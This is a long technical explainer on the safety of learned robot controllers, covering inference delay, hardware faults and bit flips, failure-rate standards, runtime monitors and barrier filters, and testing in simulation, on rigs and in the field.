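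| Method | Failure it targets | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous execution | None | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | Jumps between chunks | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking, built into training | Jumps between chunks | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH | Outdated observations | 57–61% | 49–56% |
| A2C2 | No correction within a chunk | 70% | 58% |

The VLASH figures are probably too favourable, because the simulation supplied the arm's true future position, which a real robot would have to estimate.

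The methods ranked differently on Kinetix, a set of simulated tasks such as throwing and balancing. A2C2 again did best at long delays, solving over 90% of tasks at a delay of 8 steps, where plain asynchronous execution solved less than 40%. But delay hardly affected the trained version of real-time chunking here, though it had lost about half its success rate on LIBERO.

Real-time chunking lost most of its advantage on LIBERO when the delay exceeded 8 steps, although Black and colleagues found no loss at about 16 steps on their robots. The two experiments used different policies and tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a team can't assume a method will tolerate as much delay on its own robot as it did on another. Agouzoul kept the delay fixed within each test, whereas real delays vary.

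### A slow model with a fast controller

Another approach takes the large model out of the loop that produces commands. In a split design, a large model interprets the scene and the instruction at its own rate, while a smaller network produces commands from the latest images and the large model's most recent output. Helix, from Figure AI, and GR00T N1 both pair a slow model with a fast one.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, measured how much more often a robot's commands update when a fast network runs without waiting for a large model. The fast network takes 50 milliseconds per update, including image preparation, so it updates the commands 20 times a second regardless of the large model's size. When the robot has to wait for both, the commands update 9.7 times a second with a large model of 0.8 billion parameters and 4.1 times with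 one of 8 billion.

In simulation, the split design succeeded 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the synchronous one. With 250 trials per design, chance could explain these differences. On a real humanoid robot, the split design succeeded in 23 of 24 trials and the synchronous one in 16 of 24. That is stronger evidence, but the two systems also differed in how they blended overlapping chunks, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the blending.

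When the fast network had trained only on images and interpretations from the same moment, the split design did no better than the synchronous one at any size. The fast network had to train with out-of-date interpretations, and it also needed its own view of the scene. Without that view, success with the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 69.5% to 55%.

The split helps with timing evidence because only the fast network has to meet the deadline for new commands. But even the fast network is far too large for existing formal verification tools. It can also send wrong commands on time. For example, it will continue the previous task if the large model has not yet processed the instruction "stop".

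### Hardware for particular policies

Designers can also shorten the computation by fitting the policy and the processor to each other. The weights of BitVLA, a policy in Nguyen and colleagues' study, are all −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. Storing them compactly shrank the file from 5.6 to 1.34 gigabytes but didn't make the policy faster. To speed it up, Nguyen and colleagues had to write a routine for the GPU's matrix circuits. The routine cut the time per command from 407 to 101 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to fit in a robot, and the policy still succeeded in every simulated trial.

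*Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models with Weight Precision Rising over the Flow* (2026) uses more precise weights in later refinement steps. A bound on the rounding error would then have to cover a different number format at each step.

*Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) finds that smaller processors can beat flagship GPUs on cost and energy while still meeting real-time limits. The paper also proposes faster ways to run existing policies, though these may lose some accuracy. *Faster and Better?* (2026) measured one of them, DP-Cache, and found that it cut π0.5's computation time from 314 to 123 milliseconds. The same paper argues that errors in the benchmarks distort comparisons of such methods.

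### What a success rate applies to

Even a reader who knows the policy and the GPU can infer little about the delay. Four papers ran π0.5 on an RTX 4090.

| Source | What it measured | Time | d at 50 commands a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | One camera image, optimised software | 32 ms | 1 |
| Black and colleagues | Model only, five refinement steps | 76 ms | 3 |
| Lu and colleagues | From sending the images to receiving commands | 80 ms | 4 |
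| *Faster and Better?* | Three camera images, software not compiled | 314 ms | 15 |

Some published times also leave out part of the delay. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports a policy that runs 32 times a second, but its measurement starts with the images already on the GPU and excludes communication. On Black and colleagues' mobile robot, the steps outside the model took 42 milliseconds, or two control periods. The network can affect the delay more than the chip does. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, Agouzoul lists estimated delays of 1 step over 5G and 13 steps over 4G with a slow cloud connection, both using the same data-centre GPU.

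A success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of policy, processor, network link and robot. Changing the computer made little measured difference in Nguyen and colleagues' test on a UR10e industrial arm. They ran one policy on four combinations of processor and software whose response times differed by a factor of 33, and it succeeded in 12 to 15 of 20 trials on each. The arm waited for each new chunk, so on a tabletop where nothing else moves, a slow computer mostly makes the task take longer. If the task involved a ball in flight, which keeps moving while the policy computes, the same change of computer could determine whether every trial succeeds or fails. Even for the tabletop task, 20 trials per combination can't rule out a large difference in success rate. The 95% confidence intervals run from 39 to 78% for the lowest result and from 53 to 89% for the highest.

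Moving a policy to another computer can also change the commands it produces. When Nguyen and colleagues ported GR00T N1.6 to their software, it succeeded in 88% of simulated trials, compared with 99% for the original, and they haven't found the cause of the drop. For SmolVLA, they traced changes in the gripper commands and the success rate to the precision of the numbers that mark each input's position in the sequence.

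A policy must also be retested when it is moved to a faster computer. In Agouzoul's Kinetix tests, a version of VLASH trained for delays of up to 15 steps had a success rate at short delays almost 10 percentage points lower than a version trained for up to 4. Wang and colleagues found that a program written for a fixed time between chunks of actions misaligns them whenever the actual time differs, which makes the motion jerky.

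Engineers can at least check whether a robot is still working within the delays they tested. Real-time chunking already records the last ten delays and plans for the longest of them, but the next delay could be longer. A simple program could compare each delay with the tested range and stop the arm if a delay falls outside it. If each chunk has 50 commands and a new computation starts after every 25, the program would have to act within half a second of that start, because the remaining 25 commands run out by then.

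## Hardware faults and independent safety systems

A program that stops the arm when a delay grows too long is useful only if it still works after the policy's computer has failed. Safety engineers distinguish two causes of failure. In a random hardware fault, a correctly designed part breaks or malfunctions, such as when a motor winding burns out or a particle from space changes a bit in memory. Engineers can't predict when such a fault will happen, but they can estimate how often. A design error, or systematic fault, is in every copy from the start and shows up whenever the right conditions occur. The overflow that destroyed Ariane 5 was a design error, which is why the backup unit failed too.

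If a neural network overlooks a worker in an unusual coat, that is also a design error in this sense. The network will make the same mistake whenever it is given the same image, even if it runs on a second computer. Hardware failure rates don't cover such mistakes.

Most faults in day-to-day work are mundane. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) recorded 30 fault incidents on 22 of 96 robots. Nineteen began with a computing or network problem, such as a computer running out of memory, and nine with a fault in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors. In the other two, the robot wasn't ready, for example because it was switched off. The median computing or network fault lasted 15 minutes. Such faults reduce output but harm nobody if the robot stops safely. Faults are dangerous when the machine keeps operating with wrong numbers.

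### Catching faults in memory and processors

Error-correcting memory stores check bits along with the data. A small version has seven bits, with check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 and data bits in the other four. Check bit 1 keeps the number of ones in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even. Check bit 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check bit 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail. Adding 2 and 4 gives the position of the error, so the memory can flip that bit back. One more check bit, covering all the others, lets the memory detect that two bits have flipped, although it can't tell which. Computers commonly use eight check bits for every 64 bits of data.

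How much bit flips matter depends on where the machine is and how much memory it has. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit. At that rate, the 256 kilobytes of memory on the satellite InnoCube would have one flip about every two and a half years. The 450 million weights of the robot policy SmolVLA, stored with 16 bits each, would have between three and four a day.

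Ordinary hardware can still do well in orbit. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes the flight of a commercial NVIDIA Jetson computer. Checks of every stored file 6 and 12 months after launch found no corruption, but no test checked whether the graphics processor calculated correctly.

Check bits in memory can't catch an error in a calculation. To catch these errors, designers run two processor cores in lockstep, so that both execute the same instructions and a circuit compares the results. The second core often runs a few clock cycles behind, so that a brief dip in voltage disturbs the two at different instructions. A mismatch shows that one result is wrong but not which one, so the machine has to repeat the calculation or go to a safe state. With three cores, the circuit can use the result that the majority produce.

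Self-tests look for faults that haven't yet had any effect. The processor runs known patterns through its own circuits and memory, then compares the results with the correct ones. Without such tests, one of two redundant parts could be broken for years, and nobody would notice until the other failed.

Tedeschi and colleagues combined several of these methods in a neural network accelerator for satellites. Error-correcting codes protect its connection to memory, and the small circuit that controls the calculation exists in three copies. The two halves of the large array that does the multiplications can either perform the same calculation at slightly different times and compare results, or share the work. Comparing lowers throughput by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%, whereas sharing lowers them by 5% and 11%. A satellite can use the first mode while it avoids a collision and the second while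 it sorts pictures of clouds. The whole design takes 15% more chip area than an unprotected one, while duplicating everything would at least double the area.

The team measured the benefit by injecting faults into a gate-level simulation of the chip. Comparing the two halves cut the number of faulty runs by 96%. The repair has a built-in time limit, which matters for a control loop because the worst-case execution time has to include the repair.

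### What a flipped bit does to a network

The harm depends mostly on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. A single flip can change an 8-bit integer weight by at most half its range, which is an argument for quantised networks.

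Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped pairs of bits in the driving network of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system in real use. They chose pairs because standard error-correcting memory can't repair them. In a simulator, the car approached another vehicle in four traffic situations. They ran 400 drives for each method of choosing which bits to flip and when.

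| Bits flipped | Moment | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random among the 20 most influential weights | Random | 3% | 0% |
| The most harmful found by a search | Random | 21.5% | 59% |
| The most harmful found by a search | When the traffic makes an error most dangerous | 24.5% | 61% |

No collisions in 400 drives means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.75% of such random faults lead to a collision. This doesn't rule out rare harmful pairs among the network's more than 53 billion. The comparison also slightly understates the danger of random faults, because they only changed the signs of weights, while the search could pick the exponent bits, which do far more damage. Memory can detect a double flip but can't repair it, so a car that reloads the network when this happens would drive on damaged weights only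 briefly.

Robot policies show the same contrast. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 300 random bit flips did no harm to a policy in simulation, while a handful of deliberately chosen flips made it fail every time. Protecting about 3% of the model preserved its success even against 100 chosen flips. Claims that a policy resists random faults and claims that it resists sabotage therefore need separate evidence, and a designer who can't protect all of a network's memory can still protect its most critical part.

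Flipping single bits in stored weights also poorly imitates a fault in the circuits that do the arithmetic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used over three million simulator hours to inject faults into the gates of a graphics processor. Some results became zero, infinite or not a number, and only a minority of those with flipped bits had just one flipped. Placing a real chip in a particle beam is more realistic, as *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) points out, but reveals little about how a fault spread through the chip. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires extensive fault injection, but *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that trying every fault on a complex chip would be impractical. Every reported rate therefore comes from a sample of faults and depends on which ones the testers chose.

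### Failure-rate bands and what they count

A safety function, such as stopping when someone comes too close, gets a rating that depends partly on how often random faults would disable it. These ratings are called safety integrity levels (SIL) in the general standard IEC 61508 and performance levels (PL) in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. The failure-rate bands for functions that run continuously or are needed often are as follows.

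| Dangerous failures per hour | Safety integrity level | Performance level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – |

The Norwegian company Sonair makes ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor that detects people in three dimensions. Its failure rates, listed in exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), show where such a figure comes from. Dangerous faults that the sensor's self-checks detect occur at 2,801 FIT (failures per billion hours), and those they miss occur at 150 FIT, so the self-checks catch 95% of dangerous faults. The undetected faults occur at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in the band for SIL 2 and PL d.

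For one sensor, that means an undetected dangerous failure about every 760 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night, each with one sensor, would have about 1.3 such failures a year on average. The safety function also depends on other components. If the safety controller and the brakes each add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the failure rate of the whole function is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still PL d but with much less margin.

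The certificate rates protection against design errors separately, as "systematic capability", based on how the manufacturer developed the product. A failure rate could not replace this rating, because a flaw in the sensor's program would be in all 1,000 robots at once, as a flaw in the Therac-25's program was in every machine built without the old interlocks.

### Two channels that fail together

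Redundancy can bring a failure rate down a long way. Suppose two independent channels can each stop a robot, each fails dangerously at λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, and someone tests and repairs both every T = 1,000 hours. A failed channel stays unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so at a random moment the probability that a given channel has already failed is λT/2, or 0.0005. The robot loses its protection when the other channel then fails too. Since either can go first, this happens at a rate of

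2 × λ × λT/2 = λ²T = 10⁻⁹ per hour

That is a thousand times better than one channel. But suppose 5% of each channel's failures come from something the two have in common, such as a power supply. These failures disable both at once, at a rate of

0.05 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

Common-cause failures are fifty times as frequent as coincidences of two independent failures. They lower the pair from SIL 4 to SIL 3 on failure rate and make it only about twenty times as reliable as a single channel. Testing every 100 hours instead of every 1,000 would make the coincidences ten times rarer but wouldn't reduce the common-cause rate, and neither would adding a third channel on the same power supply.

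Engineers usually estimate the common share from checklists of factors such as separation, cooling and cabling, so the figure that determines the result is often the least certain one. Shared dependencies can be hard to see. In timing experiments by Martín and colleagues on a small Jetson computer, two networks running on separate computing units still slowed each other down because they shared a power budget.

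Redundancy is valuable where the designer has dealt with failures that affect both channels at once. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs offers radar and ultrasonic sensors that, with a fail-safe controller, are suitable for up to PL c or SIL 1 with one channel and up to PL d or SIL 2 with two. Combining a radar with an ultrasonic sensor should further reduce the share of failures common to both channels, since fog, dust or a loud compressed-air jet is unlikely to disrupt both sensors in the same way.

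### Running a controller that nobody has verified

If a separate safety system is reliable enough to keep the machine safe, the main controller doesn't have to be. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which can be a neural network, runs the machine because it performs well. When the machine's state reaches a set limit, a runtime monitor switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified.

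The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while there is still time for that controller to prevent an accident. On the positioning stage, the simple controller applies full braking, and the monitor uses the stopping-distance rule to trigger the switch. If the monitor switched only when the stage was about to touch the end stop, braking would start too late to prevent the collision. The monitor and the simple controller also need their own processor time, memory and power, or a crash of the complex controller could stop them too.

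The US Air Force has used a design of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continuously calculates whether the aircraft could still clear the terrain by rolling level and pulling up at 5 g. It flies this manoeuvre itself at the last moment when it would work, then returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots, including some who had blacked out. The unverified controller in this case is a person, but the monitor's calculation doesn't depend on that.

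With a learned controller, a designer also wants to know how often the monitor will intervene. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, start with a small region of states proved safe using a simplified model. They train a network on this region, test it in random simulated scenarios and enlarge the region as long as the network passes. If N random scenarios produce no violation, the probability of a violation is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, provided that (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ. About 4,600 scenarios without a violation are enough to show that the probability is at most 0.1% with 99% confidence.

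The final region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. These ratios compare volumes, so they overstate the gain in each dimension. A cart-pole's state has four dimensions, so 6.14 times the volume is about 57% more room in each. A monitor that allowed only the smaller region would still interrupt the network far more often. Curcio and colleagues ran the networks on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, including under severe disturbances, where the networks did better than the conventional and learned controllers used for comparison. The tests had no backup controller, and the statistical guarantee holds for the simulated disturbances and a limited running time.

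Another reason for the monitor to act early is that, when a policy performs a whole task, a fault can make it less likely to succeed even after the hardware recovers. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) locked one joint while robots worked, then released it after varying lengths of time. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the policy completed its task, because the robot had drifted into positions unlike those in its training data. A monitor that compares commanded and measured joint angles can detect a locked joint within a few cycles, long before the policy's behaviour looks odd.

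### A filter instead of a switch

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A barrier-function filter changes the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires. It takes a control barrier function h, which is positive or zero in safe states, and allows only commands for which

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. Among the allowed commands, the filter picks the one nearest to what the network asked for.

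For the stage, h is m − x − v²/(2b), the distance left over after full braking. With an acceleration command u, h changes at a rate of −v − vu/b. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

Suppose the stage moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and γ is 10 per second. The network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Distance to the end stop | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after the filter |
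|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 2.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 m | 0.05 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 0.10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter leaves the network's output unchanged at 0.25 m and overrides it completely at 0.1 m. It only has to compute one short formula. For a machine with many joints, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem at every step, and the time limit for solving it becomes part of the safety case.

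The inequality guarantees that the stage will stop in time only if it can brake at 5 m/s², the sensor readings are correct, and the stage reacts immediately. If the sensor reports 0.10 m when only 0.08 m remains, the stage brakes as hard as it can and still hits the stop at 0.45 m/s. A delay of 20 milliseconds uses up the same 2 cm and leads to the same collision. Engineers can subtract a margin from h for each of these errors, but they then need a trustworthy limit on how large each one can be.

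Such limits are easy to get for an end stop because it is always in the same place. A filter that protects people needs data on where they are, and safety engineers disagree about using AI to provide it.

### Whether AI may perform a safety function

Most mobile robots in warehouses protect people with a safety-rated laser scanner. When the scanner detects something inside a set zone, it triggers a protective stop, an automatic halt that doesn't depend on the navigation software. (An emergency stop does much the same when a person presses a button.)

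In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman argues that AI can plan routes and learn from past trips, but the system that stops a 3,000-pound vehicle before it reaches a worker should follow fixed rules that someone can check. That system should work even when the navigation software is wrong about what is around the vehicle. He argues that an AI safety system has no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation.

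NVIDIA takes the opposite position in its announcement of Halos for Robotics, its safety platform for robots. It writes that traditional safety was built for structured environments and can't work once robots work outside cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key". Both sides have a commercial interest. Bearman is the safety officer of the robot maker Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk*, and NVIDIA makes the chips that AI-driven safety would run on.

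The complaint about conventional scanners is fair, though. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, explains in an interview for *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026) that a 2D scanner sees one horizontal slice, usually at leg height, so it misses a person leaning towards the robot or a load hanging from the ceiling. A scanner rated PL d can overlook a leaning torso every time, because the bands above don't count a miss as a failure when the scanner is working as specified.

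Sandven adds that integrators compensate with large margins and low speeds. Suppose a forklift drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and takes 0.3 seconds to react, while someone walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The forklift needs 1.6 m to stop, and in that time the person covers 2.1 m, so the zone has to reach 3.7 m ahead. At 1 m/s, the zone only has to reach half as far. In a narrow aisle, the slower speed may be the only option.

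It is hard to show that the AI is reliable enough. If a network overlooks one person in 10,000 and meets ten people an hour, it makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 hours, a rate a thousand times too high for PL d. Strictly speaking, the bands apply to random hardware faults, but a missed detection can injure a worker just as badly. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour takes about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous miss. A fleet of 1,000 cameras could collect these hours in four months, if the conditions were varied enough and nobody changed the network during the test.

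Halos shows how much the two positions overlap in practice. Its hardware, IGX Thor, has a "safety island" that monitors the rest of the chip using redundant processors with their own memory, power and clocks. According to NVIDIA's product brief, the chip as a whole is compatible with SIL 2 for random faults and the island with SIL 3. Because the island is on the same piece of silicon as the processors it monitors, some problems, such as overheating, can cause both to fail. The platform therefore adds a separate microcontroller on the circuit board.

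In NVIDIA's main example, a forklift loading trailers keeps slowing down because its onboard safety sensors mistake the cargo and trailer walls for obstacles. Cameras around the loading area send images to a neural network that detects and tracks people. A program with a fixed set of states, running on the safety island, mutes the forklift's onboard safety system when the forklift is inside the trailer and the network detects nobody in the area. It switches the system back on as soon as someone enters. A second program checks for blocked cameras, poor light and images unlike the training data, and restores the onboard protection when it detects any of these.

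Simple logic on protected hardware makes the final decision, much as Bearman demands, but that logic depends on what a network detects. If the network misses a worker in good light, with clean cameras and an ordinary-looking image, the second program reports no problem. The island then allows the forklift to drive with its own protection muted, even though the island itself is working correctly.

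Whether an AI component can make the machine behave less cautiously seems more important than whether it belongs to the safety system. A network that can only slow a forklift or stop it sooner can't make it less safe than the scanner alone, so it needs little evidence, but a network that can mute the scanner needs evidence as strong as the scanner's own. Halos does not yet have evidence that strong. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, has inspected the trailer example as a safety concept. According to Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026), the company was still inspecting IGX Thor and Halos OS for their readiness for certification in June 2026, while the existing certificate for the operating system's core was for the road-vehicle standard. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* refers readers to the current documents for the scope of any certification.

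Better conventional sensors could narrow the dispute but not settle it. ADAR is certified and covers a half-sphere instead of a single plane, so it can detect the leaning person. But a trailer wall reflects sound as well as light, so a sensor that detects only the presence of an object would also stop the forklift for the wall. If safety depends on telling a person from a wall, someone has to verify the classifier that makes that distinction.

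### Robots that fall when the power goes off

When there is doubt, all these designs stop the machine and cut its power. This is safe for a wheeled robot whose brakes close without power, but a humanoid on two legs falls over.

EHS Today gives robot weights of up to 150 pounds (68 kg). If the robot fell like a rigid pole 1.7 m tall, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. A real robot would partly fold up and land more slowly, but it could still badly hurt a worker standing beside it. The fall also begins slowly, with a pole that leans by 1 degree taking about one and a quarter seconds to reach 20 degrees, so there is a little time to do something better.

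One answer is to keep the power on and stand still, or to crouch and then cut the power. This needs little energy. If crouching takes 2 seconds at 500 watts, it uses 1,000 joules, about a fiftieth of what a phone battery stores. The main difficulty is that balancing becomes a safety function. Stopping a wheeled robot requires working brakes, whereas crouching safely requires the computer, balance sensors, leg motors and control software all to work. If a fault in any of 12 leg joints can topple the robot, each joint would have to fail dangerously less than about 8 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour to keep the total within PL d, and that leaves no allowance for failures in the computer. If the balance controller is a neural network, a simple verified backup is no longer enough, and someone would have to build a second, verified controller that can also balance.

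Good self-checks also create a problem on humanoids. Across a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night, ADAR's detected dangerous faults would cause about 25 protective stops a year. Each stop is a nuisance on a wheeled robot, but on a humanoid it depends on the legs and the balance software working at that moment.

Current products are mostly designed to keep people out of the robot's reach or detect them earlier. Sonair says its sensor is small enough to build into a humanoid's body. NVIDIA announced that Agility will use IGX Thor and the core of Halos in the human-detection system of its humanoid Digit. The Italian company Generative Bionics covers its robot Gene.01 with a skin that senses touch, pressure and nearby objects, and gives it a separate safety controller (*Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Its first shipyard tests are due in early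 2027. Such sensors make a collision less likely, but they can't keep a robot from falling when its battery connector comes loose. To protect people from that, designers can only keep them at a distance, add a second power supply or build a body that stays up by itself, such as a torso on a wide wheeled base. A robot on such a base can't climb stairs, but "power off" is a safe state again because the robot stays upright without power.

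Safety standards are still being developed. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a committee draft, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by working group member Novanta, the work began in July 2025 and is expected to take three years.

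Until then, each manufacturer has to decide what its robot should do when it must stop halfway up a step while carrying a box. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, notes that stopping an action midway can create new risks, and recommends withdrawing, at random points, a robot's permission to act and comparing its response with an approved plan. For a humanoid, those points should include moments when it is standing on one leg.

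## Testing in simulation, on test rigs and on individual machines

Withdrawing a humanoid robot's permission to move while it stands on one leg is a useful test, but a robot that fails it may damage a leg or fall on someone. Engineers therefore start with a fully simulated machine and replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step. Each step costs more per trial than the one before, but can reveal errors that did not show up in earlier steps.

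### From the model to the field

For the positioning stage with the end stop, the steps look like this.

| Test | What is real | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The control rule | A stopping distance that is too short | Mistakes in the code |
| Compiled code on a desktop computer | The program | The integer division that turned 0.4 into 0 | Effects of the machine's own compiler and processor |
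| Code on the target processor | Program and processor | Different rounding, slow calculations | Delays from sensors, drives and other programs |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The whole embedded computer and its connections | Missed deadlines, swapped signals, wrong reactions to a dead sensor | Anything the plant model leaves out |
| Full machine | Everything but the workplace | A weak motor, a loose gearbox | Rare situations, slow wear, differences between units |
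| Field | Everything | Situations nobody thought of | Failures too rare for the hours collected |

In the hardware-in-the-loop test, a second computer replaces the motor, rail and encoder. It reads the drive commands, calculates where the stage would have moved and sends back the electrical pulses an encoder would produce there. Ariane 5's developers skipped a test of this kind. The setup lets engineers cut the encoder signal at full speed, or load the processor until a control cycle takes 50 milliseconds instead of 1, without damaging any hardware if the simulated stage hits its end stop.

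The simulating computer must also meet deadlines. If it updates the position only once a millisecond, the encoder signal is half a millisecond old on average, which is a large error for a drive that regulates current at 16 kHz. The rig also usually runs the same plant equations as the model test. If those equations leave out the play in a gearbox, neither test covers its effects.

For a policy that works from camera images, the simulator has to draw the images, and different graphics processors (GPUs) don't draw them identically. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) reports that on one set of simulated tasks, the same policy with the same random seed can score several percentage points higher or lower when the GPU changes. A small improvement measured on a different computer may therefore come from the GPU rather than the policy.

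### Searching for a failure

Random tests rarely hit the worst case. In falsification, a program searches for a scenario that violates a requirement, guided by a robustness score that measures how close each simulated run came to a violation. The score is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't. If a condition must hold throughout the run, the score is the smallest margin at any moment, and if it must hold at least once, the score is the largest margin. When two requirements must both hold, the combined score is the lower of the two.

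*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. Each 50-second run has seven throttle settings and three brake settings, so the program searches over ten numbers. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards gives a score of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives −0.21, which means the car exceeded the limit. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish the +0.42 run from one in which the car never moved, but the program can use the score to choose what to try next.

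Conventional search programs use only numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead had a language model propose the inputs, and gave it the signal names, the car's behaviour over time and the moment when the score was lowest. The model needed fewer simulations on average than established tools on 14 of 21 requirements. On six requirements, its first attempt usually produced a violation. Before the first simulation, a numerical optimiser has no information, but a model that reads "throttle" and "speed" can guess that full throttle is worth trying.

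Simulations can be slow, so it matters how many a test needs. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight competing tools, including one for models that take hours to run. That tool searches a fast approximation of the model for failures, then checks each one on the full model. The competition's problems include a neural network that holds a magnet in the air and the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. For the F-16, the tools look for a starting attitude that leads to a crash within 15 seconds. An organiser reruns every failing input the teams submit, so nobody has to trust the tool that found it.

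A search that finds no violation is harder to interpret. Yusuf and Gaaloul ran a falsification tool on conventional and learned controllers for a fuel system, a wind turbine and a steam condenser, with up to 300 simulations per search. On average, the tool found a violation in about 26 of 30 searches for the conventional controllers and about 18 of 30 for the learned ones. It also found violations of two more of the eight requirements with the conventional controllers than with the learned ones. For the condenser, a search took an average of 0.2 seconds with the conventional controller and 73.9 seconds with the learned ones.

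Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that the tool works less well on learned controllers. The learned controllers may also violate their requirements less often, and the search results alone can't distinguish between these explanations. On the condenser, however, 24 to 29 of the 30 searches on each learned version found a violation. Those controllers were faulty, and a team that stopped searching after a few seconds would probably have missed the violations.

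### Estimating how often a controller fails

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a violation is by counting violations in simulated scenarios drawn at random from a stated distribution. Curcio and colleagues used it to decide how far they could enlarge the operating regions of their cart-pole and quadrotor networks. They required 99% confidence that a network violated a requirement in at most 1% of scenarios, which takes 459 scenarios without a violation.

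Their networks passed, but for each machine, four networks trained with standard methods failed. The failed networks' violation rates in the original operating region ranged from 2.6 to 13.7% on the cart-pole and from 5.3 to 47.6% on the quadrotor. The four had reached similar average scores during training, so those scores did not reveal the differences.

*Validation of Neural Network-Based Controllers in Closed Loop Systems with UPPAAL SMC* (Bernardeschi, Cococcioni and Pagani, 2026) connects neural networks to a model checker for timed automata with random behaviour, so the scenarios can include random delays.

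The estimate applies only to the simulator and the distribution used. Curcio and colleagues trained their controllers in stages, each ending with this check. Two quadrotor networks from the first stage passed it in a simple simulator, but neither could complete a course of waypoints in a more detailed one. The course may have taken them outside the states they had been checked for, as a real flight also can.

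Even the detailed simulator supplied by the drone's manufacturer did not reveal important differences between the controllers. In three simulated runs each, two final networks and a conventional controller performed about equally well. When a powerful fan blew at the real drone, the conventional controller failed, while the network trained with artificial noise flew the smoothest path.

### What simulators leave out

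A simple model of the robot's elbow omits several effects that are large enough to matter. With a stiffness of 400 newton-metres per radian, static friction of 2 newton-metres can hold the joint up to 0.29 degrees from its target, more than half the error the requirement allows. If the gears have 0.2 degrees of play, known as backlash, the forearm can move that far while the motor stands still. A flexible forearm keeps swinging after the joint has stopped, and a slow sensor removes damping, as a slow computer does. Wear changes the friction and backlash over the years, but the simulation does not model it.

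Developers also sometimes make a simulator unrealistic on purpose. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) examines a simulated gripper whose pads had a friction coefficient of 100, far above that of real rubber. This made training easy, but an object stayed frozen between the pads even when no real gripper could have held it. With much lower friction, policies trained from scratch learned nothing, so the developers settled on a coefficient of 2. Any success rate measured with the original pads would have included physically impossible grasps.

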